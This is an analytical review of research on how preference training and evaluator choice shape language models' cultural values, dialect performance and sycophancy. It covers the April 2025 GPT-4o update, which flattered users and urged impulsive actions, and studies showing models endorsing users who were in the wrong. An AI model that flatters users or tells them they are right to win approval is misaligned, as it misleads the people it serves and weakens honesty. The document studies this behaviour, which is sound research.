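PRISM's participants mostly agreed that replies should be factual, fluent and helpful, and rated the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were divided on whether a model needs to align with their values, with answers spread widely around an average of 54.

Participants' rankings of the 21 models also varied by region. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. A single shift like this is weak evidence of a regional preference, because random samples of 100 people also produced noisy rankings and people in different regions asked about different things. A more reliable result is that no model pleased most people. American participants preferred the most popular model 45 percent of the time when they saw it alongside three others picked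 at random, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

Kirk and colleagues then sampled groups of participants, took the model each group rated highest, and checked how well it suited everyone else. Groups of ten tended to choose worse models than groups of 100. Choices made only by men tended to leave other participants worse off. Models chosen by White participants suited the American sample as a whole at least as well as those chosen by a representative group, but suited people who weren't White less well, so an average can hide a minority's loss. The experiment shows why the choice of evaluators could matter, although choosing among finished models isn't the same as training one.

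PRISM's participants held separate conversations, so they seldom rated the same replies. Zhang and colleagues ran a stricter test with 15,000 people, 3,000 from each of the five countries in the Community Alignment dataset. These respondents, who were separate from the dataset's annotators, chose among fixed replies to everyday prompts, such as a request for help talking to one's mother. Most replies varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

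People within each country differed widely, but the five national distributions were similar. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the prompts weren't political. The two dimensions originally came from questions on topics such as abortion, God and national pride, which divide countries more than requests for travel tips do. For everyday requests, someone's country is therefore a poor predictor of which of these values they will prefer in a reply.

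The researchers also had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular or self-expressive than a balanced reply. In English, nearly all the models scored as both secular and self-expressive. Only 41 percent of people had preferences at or above the lowest model scores on both dimensions. The models were less uniform in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some leaned towards traditional and survival values. Because the models weren't limited to set options, this is evidence that a shared leaning can appear in ordinary replies as well as in questionnaires.

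The 41 percent figure needs some care because the main analysis leaves out every case in which a participant preferred an ordinary reply from a Llama model, shown alongside three replies chosen to differ in values. Americans preferred the ordinary reply 61 percent of the time and Indians 35 percent. Many people whose preferences seem far from the models' therefore often liked a model's default answer best.

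Chance also explains some of the spread among people. Each person saw 20 prompts, about 14 of them on these two dimensions. With the default choices removed, a typical American's score on one dimension comes from about three choices. Someone picking at random among the three remaining replies would miss the exact midpoint about three times in four. Each model's score, by contrast, averages over all the prompts. But chance doesn't explain why the models cluster in one corner. When the researchers restored the default choices, people's preferences shifted towards self-expression but remained balanced between traditional and secular values.

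### A preference that no sample shows

This uniformity limits what evaluators can teach a model. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary sampling to draw sets of four replies to everyday prompts, each set from a single model. On average across the models, only 15 percent of sets included a traditional reply and 30 percent included a survival-oriented one. An evaluator who wanted a traditional reply therefore could not choose one in 85 percent of sets.

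Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, and both sampled replies offer secular comfort. An evaluator who wanted a reply that mentioned faith may pick the shorter or gentler of the two. Training on that choice teaches the model about length or tone and nothing about faith. Collecting more such pairs, or asking more religious evaluators to judge them, wouldn't change that.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with an evaluator whose preference was known. They had GPT-4o relabel PRISM's prompts so that the more traditional reply was always preferred, and did the same for the other three values. They then trained two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on the relabeled data. When replies were sampled independently, the trained models expressed the target value more strongly than the original models in little more than half of comparisons, which is close to chance.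 Imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning all failed in this way, even on PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 different models.

Next they tried the method they also used for Community Alignment, in which one model is told to represent diverse values and writes all four replies together. On the everyday prompts, an average of 60 percent of sets now included a traditional reply and 53 percent a survival-oriented one. Sampling more randomly varied the wording but did not reliably vary the values. When a single Llama model answered PRISM's prompts using the new method, training on its replies raised the win rates to roughly 70 to 90 percent. The model could already write such replies but seldom did so by default. GPT-4o labelled the data and scored the results, so the exact win rates depend on its judgement, but it judged every dataset in the same way.

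### Dialects, languages and countries

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, followed several open models with 7 billion parameters through training to see which users benefited. In one test, the models read transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English and had to name the secret word. Base models named it correctly only about 5 to 8 percent of the time in each dialect. The table shows how many percentage points two versions of Mistral gained from instruction tuning.

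| Instruction-tuned model | American | Nigerian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 29.3 | 20.3 | 15.2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 36.3 | 27.9 | 20.3 |

Every group gained, but the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17. Preference training afterwards had far less effect, and the only clear change was a further gain in American English for Zephyr, the model built on Mistral SFT.

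The instruction data may also explain the language results. Tülu 2's instruction data were meant to be in English, but 13 percent of the examples turned out to be in other languages. The model's reading comprehension improved in all nine languages tested. Zephyr's instruction data were 99.9 percent English, and the model got significantly worse in six of the nine languages on a second test, which asked models to find answers in a passage.

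Ryan and colleagues took 245 opinion survey questions that people in seven countries had answered, and measured how much closer each model's answers were to Americans' answers than to those from each of the other countries. The table shows this difference for Llama 2 before and after Meta turned it into a chat model.

| Compared with | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3% | 4.5% |
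| China | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Nigeria | −2.5% | 3.5% |

The other models shifted similarly, while their agreement with Germany and Australia hardly changed relative to their agreement with the United States. Meta never released the intermediate version of Llama 2 Chat from between the two training stages, so that model's shift can't be divided between the stages.

These results suggest that such a shift need not come from human annotators' opinions. Of the four preference-trained models, only Llama 2 Chat learned from human comparisons. The other three learned from GPT-4's feedback and also moved towards American opinion. Their shift may reflect preferences GPT-4 acquired in its own training, but the instruction data could also be responsible.

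Ryan and colleagues looked more closely at Starling, one of the models trained on GPT-4's feedback. They gave its reward model 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, with each of 181 countries filled in as the answer. For the 21 countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, the reward model's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' ranking. It rated the United States above 99 percent of other countries.

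Yet the Starling language model, which its developers had trained to score highly on that reward model, still ranked countries much as the original Mistral did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions like these didn't come up during preference training, so the reward model's scores didn't change the answers. Surveys of reward models are limited for the same reason. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) put OpinionQA's questions to several reward models and found that each demographic group ranked about the same with all of them, but a policy trained on other topics may never learn those leanings.

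## Deployed systems: the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and later evidence

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and completed the release the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong with the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

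### What OpenAI changed

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). After the usual instruction tuning, GPT-4o goes through reinforcement learning that combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as well as changes involving memory and fresher data.

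OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It hasn't published the signals' weights, so the following example of how this could happen uses invented numbers. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the signal from users' clicks scores it 2 points below. If clicks have 30 percent of the weight, the honest answer's combined score is 0.1 higher than the flattering answer's. If they have 40 percent, it is 0.2 lower. With a reference model that gives both answers equally often and β at 0.1, this change in weight reduces the share of honest answers at the RLHF optimum from 73 to 12 percent.

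The two statements leave some doubt about how new the click signal was. In the first, OpenAI said it already used clicks to teach its models. In the second, it said the update introduced them as an additional reward signal. It may have used them before in some other way or with less weight.

### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone and style, but nobody had explicitly asked them to check for sycophancy, and none of the tests required before deployment measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive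 response and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which were also part of the training reward. The expert testers instead judged the model by the company's written guidelines for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy.

The table separates the steps in OpenAI's explanation by how well the company supported them.

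| Step | OpenAI's account | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on users' clicks | Documented | Nothing, since the reward and its weight are private |
| Users' clicks favour agreeable answers | A general claim that this happens "sometimes", without figures | Whether people in experiments rate agreeable answers higher |
| The changes weakened the signal that had restrained sycophancy | Inferred | Nothing |
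| The new model was more sycophantic | Documented, but without a published measurement | Examples that users posted at the time |
| Users' approval led OpenAI to release it | Documented | Nothing, since OpenAI gave no figures for the test |
| Restoring the old model brought back more balanced answers | Documented | Users' experience of both versions |

The rollback doesn't identify the cause, because it removed all the changes at once. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* mentioned another possible cause, a change to the system prompt. OpenAI's Sunday fix also worked through the system prompt, so instructions could at least reduce the behaviour, whatever its cause. Each update also involves new post-training, and OpenAI hasn't said whether the instruction-tuning data changed. It is therefore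 plausible that users' clicks contributed, but the case can't show how much.

### People who were told they were right

Researchers have studied the second step in the table, that people favour agreeable answers, much more than the others. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum's voters had decided that they were. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. In one example from the study, quoted by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

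Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the sycophantic reply than after the critical one, on seven-point scales.

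| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated author varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

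Neither a warm, human-like tone nor telling participants that a person had written the reply made a significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. After a critical reply, 75 percent of participants' messages to the other person in the conflict included an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50 percent after a sycophantic reply.

So people gave higher ratings to advice that left them less willing to apologise. This is fairly good evidence that approval and benefit diverged in the imagined conflicts, because outside judges had found the person at fault. The evidence is weaker for the real conflicts, since some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also had no neutral reply and no group without advice, so they can't show whether the flattery made people less willing to apologise or the criticism made them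 more willing.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But Cheng and colleagues' participants also said they would be more likely to return to the sycophantic adviser, so a measure based on returning users could still reward sycophancy.

A correct answer can get a bad rating. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving technical problems, one participant had a mistaken theory about why a machine-learning model was performing badly. When the less sycophantic of two chatbots disagreed, the participant kept the theory and rated the chatbot's reliability as low. Another participant did badly with the more sycophantic chatbot and blamed their own poor questions. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down from either person would have been a misleading training signal.

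### Does more flattery earn more approval?

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found much less reason for concern. They gave each of 1,500 participants ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. For each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary chatbot, chatted with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning, or used no chatbot.

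Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet it moved people away from their initial leanings. Without a chatbot, the final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22. It also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot raised points people had overlooked, and that this outweighed its bias. They surveyed 249 researchers before or during the study, and 82 percent had expected the gap to widen.

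The more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on the gap, so the added sycophancy cancelled most of the benefit. Participants rated this chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, but they go against the idea that users always want more agreement. The researchers also sent the opening messages to 54 other models, all of which leaned towards the user, with no significant upward trend since 2024.

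Most of these decisions involved little personal history. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could do more harm where someone's identity or ego is involved, as in the conflicts Cheng and colleagues studied. They also cite *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) as evidence that AI can strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation. In that study, 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule.

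An experiment by Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, helps reconcile the two results. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Three were instructed to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no instructions about personality. Two hundred people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version. Another 198 each got one version's comments on emails they had written. The table also includes two automated tests. In one, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to change its answers to factual questions. The other measured how often the model accepted the assumptions in a user's account of a situation.

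| Version | Correct answers under pressure | Accepted the user's framing | Discussions that lowered the user's confidence | Gain in email quality (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 20% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| No added instructions | 59.6% | 50% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 59% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 72% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

People who discussed policy with the accuracy-first version rated it as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Its average score for respect was 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. They also trusted it less than the version without added instructions. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than that ordinary version, which was already quite agreeable. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

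Together, the three studies suggest that users rate a model lower for disagreeing with them, but little or no higher for flattery beyond what current models already provide. Cheng and colleagues found that users clearly preferred agreement to criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann found almost no preference between two degrees of agreement. If this is right, training on users' ratings would mainly discourage disagreement. The explanation isn't certain, because Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the model's manner as well as its views, and users may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so their participants never chose between a correct answer and a pleasing one.

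Actual users of ChatGPT had mixed feelings too. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns, such as the chatbot validating harmful thoughts, in about 9 percent of the user discussions it examined. Some people lost motivation when they realised the chatbot's praise for their work had been flattery. Others valued its support and used it as an accessible substitute for therapy.

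### Training sycophancy up and down

OpenAI has since used reinforcement learning to reduce sycophancy. According to the GPT-5 system card, as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, it scored the model's responses in conversations representative of real use for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI addressed the problem in training because it considered the effect of system prompts more limited. The *GPT-5.1 System Card* reports that by November 2025 OpenAI had also added tests for emotional reliance to its pre-release checks.

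xAI's models went the other way at first. For Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, the company used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve style and personality, with other AI models as judges, according to LLM Stats' *Grok 4.1*. During a two-week trial on live traffic, users preferred the new model about 65 percent of the time, as The AI Track reported in *xAI Launches Grok 4.1 Fast*. It also took the top places on a test of emotional intelligence. But xAI's own sycophancy score, on which lower is better, rose from 0.07 for the previous model to 0.19 for the version that reasons before answering and 0.23 for the one that doesn't, according to Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please*.

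This resembles the GPT-4o update, except that the developer published a measurement. However, the two products compared differ in many ways, so users may have preferred Grok 4.1 for reasons unrelated to sycophancy, and the training for personality may not have caused the rise.

By April 2026 xAI was penalising sycophancy during training. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes using a language model to judge the severity of undesirable behaviours, including sycophancy, and lowering the reward accordingly. The penalty applies either in situations designed to provoke the behaviour or across several training environments. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* again includes sycophancy among the behaviours tested.

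The evaluators in these cases are AI judges applying the company's standards rather than users applying their own. Shapira and colleagues' theory allows optimisation to lower agreement as well as raise it, and the scoring-guide experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues give this some support. They scored sycophancy from 0 to 6, and a model trained under a neutral guide averaged 2.61. All 20 models trained under guides that suppressed values such as social harmony scored lower, while 19 of the 20 trained under guides that emphasised them scored higher. The evidence for a reduction is weaker than 20 out of 20 suggests, because each model was compared with the same neutral one and none scored clearly below it individually.

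### The missing control

Deployed systems let researchers observe hundreds of millions of people asking about their own lives and work, which laboratory studies can't do. OpenAI's offline tests missed the fault in GPT-4o, but it became clear within days of real use. The company also wrote that the episode made it realise how many people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

These cases lack a second copy of the model that differs only in its preference training, but studies of open models can supply one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* compared successive checkpoints and found that preference training wasn't the main cause of any kind of sycophancy it measured. In Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, DPO raised agreement with users' opinions by 7.2 percentage points, but instruction tuning had already produced most of the total increase. Nobody outside OpenAI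 can make the same comparison for GPT-4o.

OpenAI may be able to measure how much the reward for users' clicks contributed to the April model's sycophancy. It often tests individual training changes separately before combining them, so it may still have versions of the model with and without that reward, which it could score for sycophancy and compare.
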